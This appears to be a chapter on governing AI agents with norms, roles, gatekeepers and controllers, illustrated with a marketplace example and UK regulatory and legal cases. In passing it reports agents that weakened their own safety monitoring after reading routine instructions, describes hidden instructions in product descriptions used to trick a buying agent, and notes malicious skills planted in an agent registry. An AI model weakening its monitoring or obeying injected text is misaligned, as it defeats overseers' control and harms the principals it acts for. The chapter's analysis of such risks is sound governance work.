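The treatment of legislators is weak because it defines a legislation norm as one that permits an agent to issue or abolish norms, which fails to distinguish permission to make a norm from the power to make a valid one. Suppose the marketplace has promised sellers not to change its fees before January and has forbidden the rules committee to do so, but the committee issues a new fee in December. On Jones and Sergot's account, the fee can be valid even though the committee was wrong to issue it. If legislative authority is the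 same as permission, the December fee cannot be a norm, so every seller who paid it is owed a refund.

### Delegating authority and taking it back

The head of the payments office may want a program to handle routine forfeits. She can appoint one as her deputy only if a rule makes the appointment valid, so the ability to delegate power is also an institutional power. The appointment should state the limits of the deputy's power. For example, the deputy might be allowed to forfeit deposits of up to £100 until Friday, but not to appoint a deputy of its own. The marketplace must also decide what happens if the deputy orders the forfeit of a £400 deposit. It would be sensible to treat that order as void, because the money is hard to recover once a seller has it.

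Revoking the appointment ends the deputy's power from then on, but deposits it properly took on Thursday remain valid. Until the bank hears about the revocation, it will go on obeying the deputy's orders. The bank could check a live register before each transfer, or the head could make appointments that expire after a day unless she renews them.

Principals also delegate authority to their agents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer law, and the UK's data protection regulator suggest that people who use personal AI agents check how much the agent can do without asking, and whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. They add that users can start with the most limited mode. Other organisations normally can't see these settings. As with the hospital's £900 bid, a marketplace will treat an agent's messages as binding unless its rules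 take account of the principal's limits and somebody has told the marketplace what those limits are.

An agent that receives an order has to judge whether the sender had the authority to give it. In the model of López y López and colleagues, an agent adopts a new norm only if the norm applies to it, it has not already adopted the norm, it recognises the issuer as an authority, and it has a reason to stay in the society. If a wholesaler sent out a "new rule" that buyers must pay sellers directly, such an agent would find that the wholesaler is not on its list of authorities and ignore the message.

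A language-model agent has no such list unless somebody builds one around it. It reads its principal's instructions, the marketplace's rules and a stranger's product description as text, and has to infer what each writer is entitled to decide. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The agents had failed to recognise who could authorise what. For its most important settings, an organisation can avoid relying on the agent's inference by having separate software accept a change only with the digital signature of whoever holds the relevant role.

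### Changing the rules while agents are running

A marketplace that never closes has to change its rules while auctions are under way. Suppose the rules committee cuts the payment deadline at noon on Monday, from 24 hours to 12. The hospital won auction 318 at 10:00 that morning, and under the new rule its payment would be due at 22:00 on Monday instead of 10:00 on Tuesday.

The simplest solution uses the instantiated norms described in the previous section. The hospital already has its own copy of the payment norm, with the old deadline, and the marketplace can leave that copy in force while applying the new norm to later wins. The hospital can then rely on the terms under which it bid, though the marketplace has to run two versions for a day. Replacing the copy would be riskier, because a buyer that had won on Sunday evening and planned to pay after 15 hours could be in violation as soon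 as the committee acted.

Repealing a rule also raises the question of what happens to its past effects. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which stops a rule from applying to new cases, from annulment, which treats the rule as if it had never existed. Governatori and Rotolo modelled both in logic in 2008. If the committee abrogates the deposit rule, the school does not get its £50 back. If the committee annuls the rule, perhaps because it never had the power to issue it, the school can claim a refund. The program needs to record which rule caused each transfer, or nobody will be able to work out who is owed what.

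The agents themselves may also change the rules. In 2012 Artikis described a system in which participants can interrupt their ordinary business, which he called the object protocol, and start a meta protocol, such as a vote on the object protocol's rules. Separate transition rules determine who may start the vote and what role each agent has in it. Agents can also vote on the voting rules, and so on up to a fixed number of levels. They cannot change the rules at the top level, so somebody outside the process must have chosen those.

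Some rules in this system are permanent, and a vote can change the rest, which are called "degrees of freedom". If the marketplace allowed votes only on the deadline and the deposit, its current rules would be the point (24 hours, £50) on a two-dimensional chart. Each proposal is another point, and the system can reject any that is too far from the current one. It might allow a change to (20 hours, £50) but not to (1 hour, £500). This limit protects agents from sudden large changes, but a majority could still reach (1 hour, £500) through a series of smaller ones.

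When several programs enforce the rules, a change may not reach them all at once. Serban and Minsky (2009) designed for a "convergence period" in which some programs apply the old rules and others the new ones. During that period, whether the hospital's payment counts as late could depend on which server handles it, unless every rule carries a version and a starting time.

A new norm can also conflict with what is already in the system. Ribino, Lodato and colleagues built software that checks for such conflicts and tested it on a simulated care home (*Run-time Injection of Norms in Simulated Smart Environments*). Their norms apply to goals instead of individual actions. A prohibition suspends the system's commitment to a goal in certain circumstances, and a permission widens the circumstances in which the system should pursue it. One norm prohibits a diabetic patient from having lunch before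 taking insulin. The system had two ways of providing lunch, booking a restaurant or fetching a pizza. When somebody added microwave cooking as a third, the prohibition applied to it without being rewritten.

When a norm arrives, the software checks whether it contradicts itself, is structurally incompatible with a goal, or clashes with another norm about the same goal. To illustrate a clash, Ribino and colleagues add a norm that guests may have lunch if they have done some sport. Each norm is reasonable, and the two do not conflict for most people. But if a diabetic guest has exercised and has not taken insulin, both norms apply and the system cannot determine how to behave. A check that only compared the norms' wording could easily miss this, so the software also considers the state of the world in which they apply.

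A conflict between norms still has to be resolved after it is found. One old legal rule of thumb is that the later law prevails, but here that would give the guest lunch without insulin. The legislator should probably have to say which norm prevails before the new one takes effect, because a program that chooses by date or length cannot take into account that one norm protects somebody's health.

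### One agent, two organisations

The hospital's agent must follow the hospital's rules as well as the marketplace's. Suppose the hospital requires a second signature on payments above £500, and the only person who can sign is away until Wednesday. The agent has just won paper for £900, and the marketplace requires payment by Tuesday morning, so the agent will have to break one of the two rules. Neither organisation can repeal the other's rule. Neither is likely to notice the conflict in advance, because the hospital keeps its purchasing rules private and the marketplace did not write its own with them in mind. Only the agent and its owner can compare the two sets of rules.

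López y López and colleagues describe one way in which an agent could choose, which they call a pressured strategy. The agent lists the goals that obeying the norm would hinder and the goals that the punishment would hinder. If obeying would hinder nothing, the agent obeys whenever the punishment would hurt, and otherwise ignores the norm. If obeying has a cost, the agent obeys only when

importance(goals hindered by punishment) > importance(goals hindered by obeying)

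In a tie, the agent disobeys. This works badly between organisations, because the agent ends up serving whichever one punishes harder. If a hospital never disciplined anybody for a missing signature, its agent would pay without a signature to save a £50 deposit.

The conflict is easier to deal with before it arises. The agent owes £900 only because it chose to bid, so it could have compared the rules before bidding, then either obtained the signature or stayed out of the auction. The hospital could also tell the agent always to put hospital rules first, and accept the occasional lost deposit. Or the two organisations could negotiate, as with the social contract that gave the hospital 48 hours to pay.

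### Societies with no accepted authority

All these arrangements assume that the agents accept somebody's authority. On the open internet, agents from many developers may have no common rules and recognise no authority. Some researchers have concluded that a society of such agents needs peer pressure, where agents criticise a member that breaks a norm or refuse to deal with it.

López y López and colleagues restrict punishment to defenders because, if every agent may punish, several may punish the same offender for the same act. Selfish agents may also demand unjust punishments, and offenders may refuse to accept just ones. If no agent is responsible for punishing, offenders may go unpunished. Peer pressure can avoid some of these problems when agents only refuse to trade with an offender, since this needs no special authority. But if many agents refuse separately, the offender can end up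 permanently banned without anyone having decided on the ban or being able to lift it.

OpenClaw is an ecosystem of AI agents that individuals and companies run independently. Anybody can publish new skills for the agents in an open registry. The agents also use Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of which were active when researchers studied it. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) assessed the ecosystem against the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that any viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divided these four functions into sixteen institutions, and those into 64 yes-or-no items. Public evidence showed at most 19 per cent of the items in place, or between 17 and 30 per cent under different assumptions. The ecosystem had plenty of technical infrastructure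 but almost no active governance.

This is good evidence that institutions do not appear by themselves in the first few months. It is weaker evidence against peer pressure, because a society that worked well through informal disapproval would also score badly on a checklist of institutions. Ruan also cites more direct findings. Yee and Sharma saw norms form among Moltbook's agents, but attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded only 6.7 per cent of the time. In a separate attack, somebody placed 1,184 malicious skills in the registry. Registries with undisputed owners suffer such attacks too, but an owner can delete the files and close the account, while peers can only warn each other.

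A group can govern itself without an outside authority. Elinor Ostrom, who co-authored the ADICO grammar, studied communities that had shared limited resources for generations, and found that the successful ones made, administered and enforced their own rules. Pitt and colleagues (2012) programmed six of her eight design principles into a simulation in which agents drew on a common pool, and switched each principle on or off. The more principles were on, the more likely the pool was to last. The researchers programmed the agents themselves, so the result may not apply to agents built by strangers. Members of Ostrom's communities also expected to meet again, an expectation that agents may not share if they can return under new names.

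Peer pressure seems most promising for conventions that everyone benefits from following, such as what to call something. Where an agent can profit by cheating and then leave, somebody has to hold a deposit, and the agents must accept the holder's power to keep it if they cheat.

### Authority over the organisation

An organisation's rules are subject to the law. Four UK regulators have been working out what that means for personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers. They are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose joint statement *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026) set out how existing law applies to such agents.

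On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor and the Minister for AI. The letter reported on their joint work and, according to the DRCF (2026), set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The letter creates no new duties for firms. In the terms used above, the regulators wrote mostly as defenders, telling the legislators how enforcement was going.

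Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. The CMA had spent several weeks discussing consumer law with Meta, which changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. Talks continue, and the CMA expects such terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under UK consumer law an unfair term does not bind the consumer, so a company has no power to create an obligation by writing one, whether or not anybody fines it.

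The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Companies may come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). A company cannot avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a mere provider (Stan, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, 2026). A marketplace might therefore need a licence if its shopping agent arranges credit, even if it never needed one to run auctions.

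The ICO has been asking who is responsible for what in a chain of suppliers. Its call for evidence ran from 8 October to 20 November, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests in it. Eight concern transparency, such as how a company can show a user afterwards what an agent did and with whose data. Five concern security, including logs that record each agent's identity beside its actions and reveal any tampering. Another five concern accountability, and one asks what developers should tell the businesses that deploy their agents, so that each knows its legal role. Data protection law gives the main duties to the "data controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. Those roles are hard to assign when one company's agent decides on its own to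 call another company's tool.

The regulators made clear in an earlier DRCF paper that "my agent did it" is no defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The paper gives model makers a part in monitoring and emergency controls, and makes the businesses that deploy agents responsible for overseeing them in operation. The ICO announced in *Next steps* that it is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will draw on the evidence.

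The ICO can apply data protection law but cannot rewrite it. Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that the ICO made enquiries in October with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, and has found nobody in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that the way developers now train large models makes compliance technically difficult, and raised that problem with the government.

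These agents will also use government services, to apply for benefits or renew a licence on somebody's behalf. Loosemore knew of no senior figure who had published a position on how public services should treat agents, and warned that if ministers wait, technology companies will decide this in their own interests.

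## Open and closed membership, and how agents are admitted

An organisation can apply its rules only to agents it can recognise, so it has to decide which agents may join and how. Some organisations deal with any agent that connects to them, and others run only programs they wrote themselves. Most of the businesses that AI agents now visit are somewhere in between. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree over whether a shopper's agent needs Amazon's permission to enter its site, and their dispute reached a US appeals court in 2026.

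### Four kinds of membership

Paul Davidsson divided societies of software agents into four categories in 2001. In their paper for the 2005 AISB volume, *On the Potential of Norm-Governed Behavior in Different Categories of Artificial Societies*, Davidsson and Johansson asked how far the owner of each kind of society can make agents follow norms.

| Category | Who may join | Who builds the agents | Example today |
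|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Any agent that starts interacting | Anybody | The public web |
| Semi-open | Any agent that a gatekeeper admits | Anybody | A shop that lets customers' AI agents sign in |
| Semi-closed | Outsiders, through an agent made for them | The organisation | eBay's automatic bidding |
| Closed | No outsiders | The organisation | The robots in an Amazon warehouse |

The public web is an open society, which an agent joins by requesting a page. Nobody can list the members, fix their roles or check that they obey the rules, so an open society is very flexible but offers little stability or trust. Its agents could form coalitions and police one another, but Johansson's earlier work indicated that rational agents don't do this unless their designers build them to cooperate, because each could gain by exploiting the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes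 the same problem for a company that sends an agent into an open society and may not know whom another agent works for, what its incentives are, or even whether it is an AI. The company can restrict its own agent to a narrow range of actions, or try to build trust under several overlapping authorities.

In a semi-open society, an agent from any developer may apply, but a gatekeeper decides whether to admit it and can offer more services to agents it trusts more. The organisation loses a little flexibility but gains a good deal of stability and trust, since it knows who is present and can remove members. It still has no control over how outsiders build their agents. Davidsson and Johansson's example was Kazaa, a file-sharing service whose users had to connect to a central server before swapping files. Kazaa's owner made money by bundling advertising software with its program. Other developers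 wrote an advertising-free version that followed the same protocol, and the owner tried, with little success, to shut down the sites that distributed it.

A semi-closed society creates agents for outsiders but does not admit agents they have built themselves. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum price and eBay's own program raises the bid as needed, up to that limit. All the agents run the organisation's code, so it knows everything they might do, which makes the society more stable and easier to trust than a semi-open one. It is less flexible, because no bidder can use a cleverer strategy than the program provides. Customers also have to reveal their preferences. A hospital that keeps the highest price it will pay secret in a semi-open marketplace would have to reveal it in a semi-closed one. Davidsson and Johansson expect customers to leave if the organisation misuses such information. They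 do not settle who is responsible for what the agents do.

The designers of a closed society know every agent before the system starts and can specify exactly which agents interact and why. This gives them the most stability and trust, but they have to change the design to add a new agent.

These categories are ranges on a scale. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) measures openness as the smallest number of steps needed to change a model of the system so that it can accommodate a new agent, with zero steps for a perfectly open system. The number depends on which agent wants to join. The office-supplies marketplace could admit another buyer without changing anything, but admitting an agent that sells delivery insurance would require a new role, new norms and new kinds of message.

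Davidsson and Johansson conclude that the more open a society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers for good behaviour. A marketplace operator who wants to admit strangers' agents but keep some control will probably make the marketplace semi-open, and will then depend heavily on its gatekeeper.

### Admission, step by step

Suppose the hospital's agent applies to the marketplace as a buyer. The gatekeeper first has to establish whose agent it is. The hospital probably rents the agent from a supplier that operates it, so at least two parties are involved. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) proposes that the operator prove its identity with a digital signature. The operator signs each message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check who signed the message and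 that nobody has altered it.

The signature shows which operator sent the message, but not that the hospital authorised it. To show authorisation, a hospital employee can sign in on the marketplace's own page and approve a token, a credential that lets the agent use the hospital's account within stated limits. OAuth, a standard that many websites use for sign-in, works this way. Without a token, the agent would need the employee's password and could then do anything she can. The agent should also check the marketplace's identity before it pays a deposit.

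Next, the gatekeeper checks what the agent can do. In OperA, the organisation model with social contracts, the organisation's designer programs the gatekeeper, while outsiders may program the agents that apply for other roles. Researchers later extended OperA by attaching a list of required capabilities to each role. There are four types: actions the agent can carry out, things it can perceive, messages it can send and goals it can achieve. The marketplace's buyer role might require:

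```
cap_buyer(ableToDo,       transfer_money)
cap_buyer(ableToPerceive, auction_closed)
cap_buyer(ableToSay,      bid)
cap_buyer(ableToAchieve,  paid_within_24_hours)
```

The agent asks to become a buyer, the gatekeeper asks about each capability in turn, and the agent answers. If the agent has them all, it gets the role. The designer can make this strict with a norm for the gatekeeper itself:

F_gatekeeper(admitted(Agt, Role) | ∃c ∈ cap(Role) ∧ c ∉ cap(Agt))

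The gatekeeper may not admit an agent to a role if the agent lacks a capability that the role requires. The agent is also obliged to keep each required capability for as long as it holds the role. If buyers must be able to pay, a buyer whose bank freezes its account would therefore be in breach immediately, and the marketplace could stop it from bidding before it missed a payment.

Admitting only agents that meet every requirement is often impractical, so the gatekeeper may negotiate. It could insist on only the most important capabilities, or suggest a different role. The OperA extension illustrates this with simulated robots that find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in a given order. A robot that cannot recognise colours cannot work as a searcher, but the gatekeeper can offer it the role of deliverer. If an agent cannot pay, the marketplace could let it watch prices but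 not bid. Each requirement the gatekeeper drops gives agents more freedom and the organisation fewer guarantees.

The agent then has to accept the terms, including any that it negotiated, such as the hospital's 48 hours to pay. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, treat acceptance as voluntary because an agent can always stay out or leave. This is convincing if the hospital can choose among several marketplaces, but if one marketplace sells nearly all the country's office supplies, the hospital may accept its terms only because it has few other places to buy them.

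Finally, the agent receives its rights and duties. Derakhshan and colleagues describe software that assigns them while the system is running. They apply it only to external agents, which other people have designed. The marketplace's designers can program internal agents, such as its auction manager, to obey. An external agent gets one of a few broad roles, such as buyer or seller, based on its first action. After that, its rights and duties can change when an agent enters or leaves, an agent acts, the environment changes, or a deadline passes. The software records each event as a fact, a rule engine works out which norms now apply, and a reporting component notifies the agents concerned. For example, when the hospital's agent bids, it could gain a right to an acknowledgement from the auctioneer within a set time.

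The designer must also decide how much of a norm to build into the role. For example, a marketplace may require a member to pay if it has made a bid, the auctioneer has accepted the bid, and the bid is the highest when the auction closes. If "member" is the only role, the norm has to state all three conditions. If there is a role called "successful bidder", the norm needs no conditions, because everyone in that role must pay. According to Derakhshan and colleagues, defining many narrow roles takes more work in advance, while a few broad ones leave each agent with a large and possibly conflicting set of norms to sort out while it is operating. Narrow roles may suit language-model agents better, since the marketplace could put only the few norms that currently apply into the agent's prompt.

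### Ability and future conduct

An applicant can lie about its capabilities, so the OperA extension offers the gatekeeper several ways to check them. The gatekeeper can ask for a certificate from a trusted third party, look at the agent's reputation, or give the agent a trial run. It could also demand the agent's code and analyse it, though this is complicated even for conventional programs and would reveal little about a language model. A trial run is probably the most useful check for the marketplace, which could hold a mock auction and see whether a payment arrives.

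However, even a perfect check shows only what the agent can do. The extension defines a capability as necessary but not sufficient for the corresponding behaviour. The hospital's agent could pay promptly in the mock auction, where no real money is at stake, and default a month later because the price of paper has fallen.

The agent may also change after the check. Its operator can replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions, so the agent that bids might share only a name and a key with the one that passed the test. A dishonest seller could also hide instructions in a product description and trick the agent into buying something the hospital doesn't want. The agent could make that purchase because the marketplace required it to be able to transfer money.

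A record of the agent's behaviour since joining is better evidence of what it will do next, though not proof. The gatekeeper can consult this record when the agent applies again, if it recognises the agent.

### Leaving, expulsion and return

When an agent leaves, the norms attached to its role normally stop applying to it. If the duty to pay belongs only to the buyer role, an agent could therefore win an auction, resign and owe nothing. The marketplace can prevent this by making the hospital liable for the debt, or by keeping the deposit until the agent has paid. It should also cancel the agent's token so that the agent can't keep bidding after it leaves.

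A gatekeeper can also expel a member, but it has to decide whom to ban. If a marketplace bans the key of a hospital's agent, the hospital can return the next day with an agent from another supplier. If it bans the supplier, it shuts out every other customer who uses that supplier's agents. Banning the hospital is fairer, since it is responsible for its agent's debts, but this works only if the marketplace confirmed at the start who owned the account and can recognise the hospital if it returns under another name.

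*Emergent Democracy* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi on what happens when traders can change their names. Participants bought and sold items in groups. When sellers had fixed identities tied to their past behaviour, the quality of transactions was high. When participants could change identities and the system tracked only positive reputation, quality started low but rose over time, approaching the level of the market with fixed identities. One likely reason is that traders had an incentive to keep a name with a good record, even though cheats could escape a bad one by changing names.

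A marketplace that cannot stop expelled buyers from returning could use this result by giving every newcomer a low spending limit and requiring a large deposit, then raising the limit and reducing the deposit as the newcomer pays its bills. An expelled buyer would have to start again under the strictest terms, but honest newcomers would face the same terms, and the early trades might still go badly.

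### Google's agent and robots.txt

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, such as the programs that collect pages for search engines, which pages to avoid. In the ADICO grammar, the file contains prohibitions with no "or else", meaning no stated penalty for breaking them. The file doesn't block access, so it works only if the crawlers' operators choose to respect it.

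Google generally does not apply robots.txt to Google-Agent, its name for agents on its servers that browse and act on websites when a user asks. It classes them as "user-triggered fetchers" rather than crawlers because a person has requested each visit. The distinction makes some sense, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. But a website's owner may have written the file to limit all automated traffic, and an agent can make far more requests than a person would.

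A site that wants to keep Google-Agent out has to block it with a firewall or a similar tool. Many sites block it by accident. *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide that Google published on 17 November for sites that want to admit Google-Agent. Each of the agent's requests includes a text header containing "Google-Agent" and comes from an address on a list Google publishes. Some requests also carry a cryptographic signature. The header alone is weak evidence that a request comes from Google, because any program can send the same text. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, can check these signals for a site, and Google asks security services to let verified requests skip the tests meant to stop bots.

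The guide also lists six reasons why a site might still refuse the agent after the site's operator has decided to allow it. One is a limit on requests from each internet address, which the agent can exceed because requests from many Google users come from the same pool of addresses. The agent also has trouble with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) that appear within a page, and with adding items to a basket.

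These problems arise because sites designed their defences to separate people from bots. Loosemore points out that such defences can detect suspicious or unusually heavy traffic, but not whether a genuine customer asked the software to cancel a contract. Google's signals show only that a request comes from Google, so the site must still find out which user is behind it and what that user has allowed.

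### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user, including in the password-protected parts of Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued it in November 2025 under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation and had sent private user data to its own servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that her ruling did not depend on whether Amazon's users had let Perplexity's assistant into their accounts.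 She followed an earlier case in which a company had kept using Facebook members' accounts, with the members' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. It considered who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to an extract from the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges concluded that the user was the one visiting Amazon. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes their description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Amazon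 was unlikely to win under the Californian law for the same reason.

Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and did not settle whether an AI company could be liable under other laws. The case has gone back to the lower court. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the fact that Comet works through the user's device, so an agent that visits sites from its operator's own servers, such as Google's, may not get the same protection. The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken these two laws, and it did not order Amazon to serve agents.

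Amazon has reasonable grounds for wanting to set terms of entry. It runs the servers and has to protect its customers' accounts. An assistant that sends screenshots of a logged-in page to another company creates a risk that Amazon cannot assess. A membership rule also has little effect if members can bring in guests the organisation has refused.

Perplexity mainly argued that users are entitled to this kind of help. It told the court that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). If Perplexity is right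 about Amazon's motive, the dispute resembles the one over Kazaa, whose owner also objected to a program that let users avoid advertising.

Loosemore observes that solicitors, carers and accountants already represent people in their dealings with organisations. A client chooses a solicitor, who gives their name and can show that the client appointed them. Users could likewise choose their own agents, and sites could require those agents to identify themselves and prove their authority. A site could still refuse an agent with poor security, but lost advertising revenue would not be a sufficient reason. However, the site makes this judgement itself, and its stated reason may not be the real one.

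### Between blocked and full access

On 6 October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced an open standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as development partners. According to the protocol's website, either a company currently blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the user and can do everything the user can. Companies then put more effort into detecting agents, and agents into avoiding detection.

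The protocol adds levels in between. In the website's example, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user has signed in, and requires the user's approval before the agent books. A company publishes a file at a standard address on its website that tells agents how to start a session, how to sign in and which services they can use. The agent checks that the sign-in server lists the company's domain as one it serves. An agent can start as a guest and ask about stock or returns without signing in. If the task needs an account, the user signs in, usually on the company's own page, and chooses between read-only access and permission to make changes. The first draft had only those two levels, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), which tracks the standard independently. The company decides which agents to allow, and either the company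 or the user can revoke access.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the draft. The agent signs its requests for access with its own keys. With every request, it must also supply fresh proof that it holds the key belonging to its token, so somebody who copied only the token could not use it. For an important action, the company sends a numbered proposal and the user approves that exact version. If the price of the hospital's paper changed after the purchasing manager approved it, the marketplace would have to ask again.

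Each company also receives a different identifier for the same user, so that it cannot learn who the user is elsewhere. This protects privacy, but it also means that a second marketplace could not tell from the identifier that the first had expelled this buyer for not paying. The two could not pool their records unless they had some other way to recognise the buyer.

The standard appears to have spread quickly. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports Sierra's announcement that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically and that Meta's agent Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. More than 100 companies had become design partners by the release of version 1.0 in November. But when PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and the company Mercury on 17 November, all four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only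 for 1.0 could not have used them. Signed approvals, and payments tied to a particular approval, were still planned for later.

Neely asks who governs the standard, who can change its default terms, and whether an uncertified agent can still reach a business that adopts it. These seem the right questions, because Meta makes one of the agents that will use the standard and so, like Amazon, has an interest in the terms of entry. The announcement also left open who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

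### Agents that do not declare themselves

Under Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" proposal, an organisation would run three checks on every request with serious consequences. It would first verify the operator's signature, then confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and has not expired or been cancelled, and finally apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a list of allowed actions. If the request passes, the organisation carries it out and sends the user a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

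OperA's gatekeeper examines an agent when it applies for a role, whereas these checks continue while the agent is active, so they offer some protection if an operator later changes the model or an attacker hijacks the agent. If a hijacked agent tried to order £20,000 of printers, for example, the organisation could still refuse because the user had permitted only £500.

The signature and permission checks work only if the agent presents something to check. Many agents operate the user's own browser or phone apps, so the site may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as from the user, and the agent then looks like an ordinary logged-in customer. Software that analyses behaviour can sometimes identify clicks that are likely to come from a program, according to Loosemore, but it cannot reliably establish whether the customer authorised that program.

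In that case the gatekeeper never checks the agent. The customer was admitted earlier, perhaps years ago, and the agent now uses her role, rights and good reputation without having passed any test. If the site expels a particular agent, its developer can bring it back inside customers' browsers, and the site can then do little except ban the customers. A shop may therefore be semi-open to agents that declare themselves but effectively open to undeclared agents that use a customer's login.

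Membership rules can give developers a reason to hide their agents, for example if a site makes declared agents solve puzzles or refuses them outright. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, developers of agents that work through the user's device also have less to fear from US computer-access law. A site can encourage developers to declare their agents by offering benefits, such as a direct connection that is faster than clicking through pages. This is part of the Personal Agent Protocol's appeal, but developers who expect a refusal still gain by hiding their agents.

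For this reason, Loosemore recommends treating a login as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not as proof that a person is acting. The organisation should cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, issue receipts and provide a way to undo mistakes, whether a person or a program is using the account.

An agent that controls the browser can click "yes" on a confirmation request, and one that reads the user's email can find a code sent there. The marketplace would therefore have to reach the hospital through a channel the agent does not control, such as a phone call to the purchasing office. It could do this for an order of £5,000, but if it called about every box of pens, the staff would soon start approving orders without listening.

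## Controllers that stand between an agent and the organisation

An organisation can try to build the ability to follow rules into a newly admitted agent, or it can leave the agent unchanged and assign it a controller, a trusted program that checks the agent's messages or actions before they take effect. A controller suits an organisation that admits strangers' agents, because it works the same way whether the agent is a BDI program, a language model or a person. The organisation only has to make sure that everything the agent does there passes through the controller.

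### A law that every controller carries

Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, designed controllers for groups whose members come from different organisations and have little reason to trust one another. They define such a group as ⟨L, A, CS, M⟩, where L is the law, A is the set of agents, CS contains a control state for each agent, and M is the set of messages the agents may exchange under the law. A control state is a short list of facts about one agent, such as role(regulator) or budget(3). The agent's controller keeps this list, and the agent cannot edit it.

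The law applies to certain events, called regulated events, of which the paper describes four kinds:

- *sent*: a message from the agent reaches its own controller
- *arrived*: a message from elsewhere reaches the controller of the agent it is meant for
- *obligationDue*: a deadline set earlier has passed
- *exception*: an operation has failed, for example because the recipient is not responding

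When one of these events occurs, the controller works out the law's ruling, which is a list of operations. These operations can add, remove or change facts in the control state, forward a message to the recipient's controller, deliver a message to the controller's own agent, and set or cancel a timed obligation. If the list is empty, the controller does nothing, so a message goes no further. The controller finishes one ruling before it starts on the agent's next event, so an agent cannot spend the same money twice by sending two messages at once.

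A message normally passes through two controllers, the sender's and the recipient's, and both must apply the same law. To check this, the sender's controller attaches a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law, and the recipient's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own copy. A controller with an outdated copy would reject messages sent under the current law.

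Sending messages under the law is voluntary, but anyone who wants to use a database that accepts only such messages has to accept the law.

### Three queries

Minsky and Ungureanu's main example is a database with many clients. A regulator limits the load by giving clients budgets, each query costs one unit, and clients may give units to each other. Suppose that the database holds the office-supplies marketplace's past prices, and that the hospital's agent and a clinic's agent both use it. The law has five rules:

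- R1: An agent with role(regulator) may send giveBudget(v) to any agent.
- R2: An agent with at least v units may send moveBudget(v) to another. Its controller subtracts v from its budget and forwards the message as giveBudget(v).
- R3: When giveBudget(v) arrives, the recipient's controller adds v to the recipient's budget and delivers the message.
- R4: If an agent with a budget above zero sends a query, its controller subtracts 1 and forwards the query.
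- R5: When a query arrives at the database, the database's controller delivers it.

Both clients start with nothing. The regulator then grants the hospital three queries, and the hospital gives one of them to the clinic.

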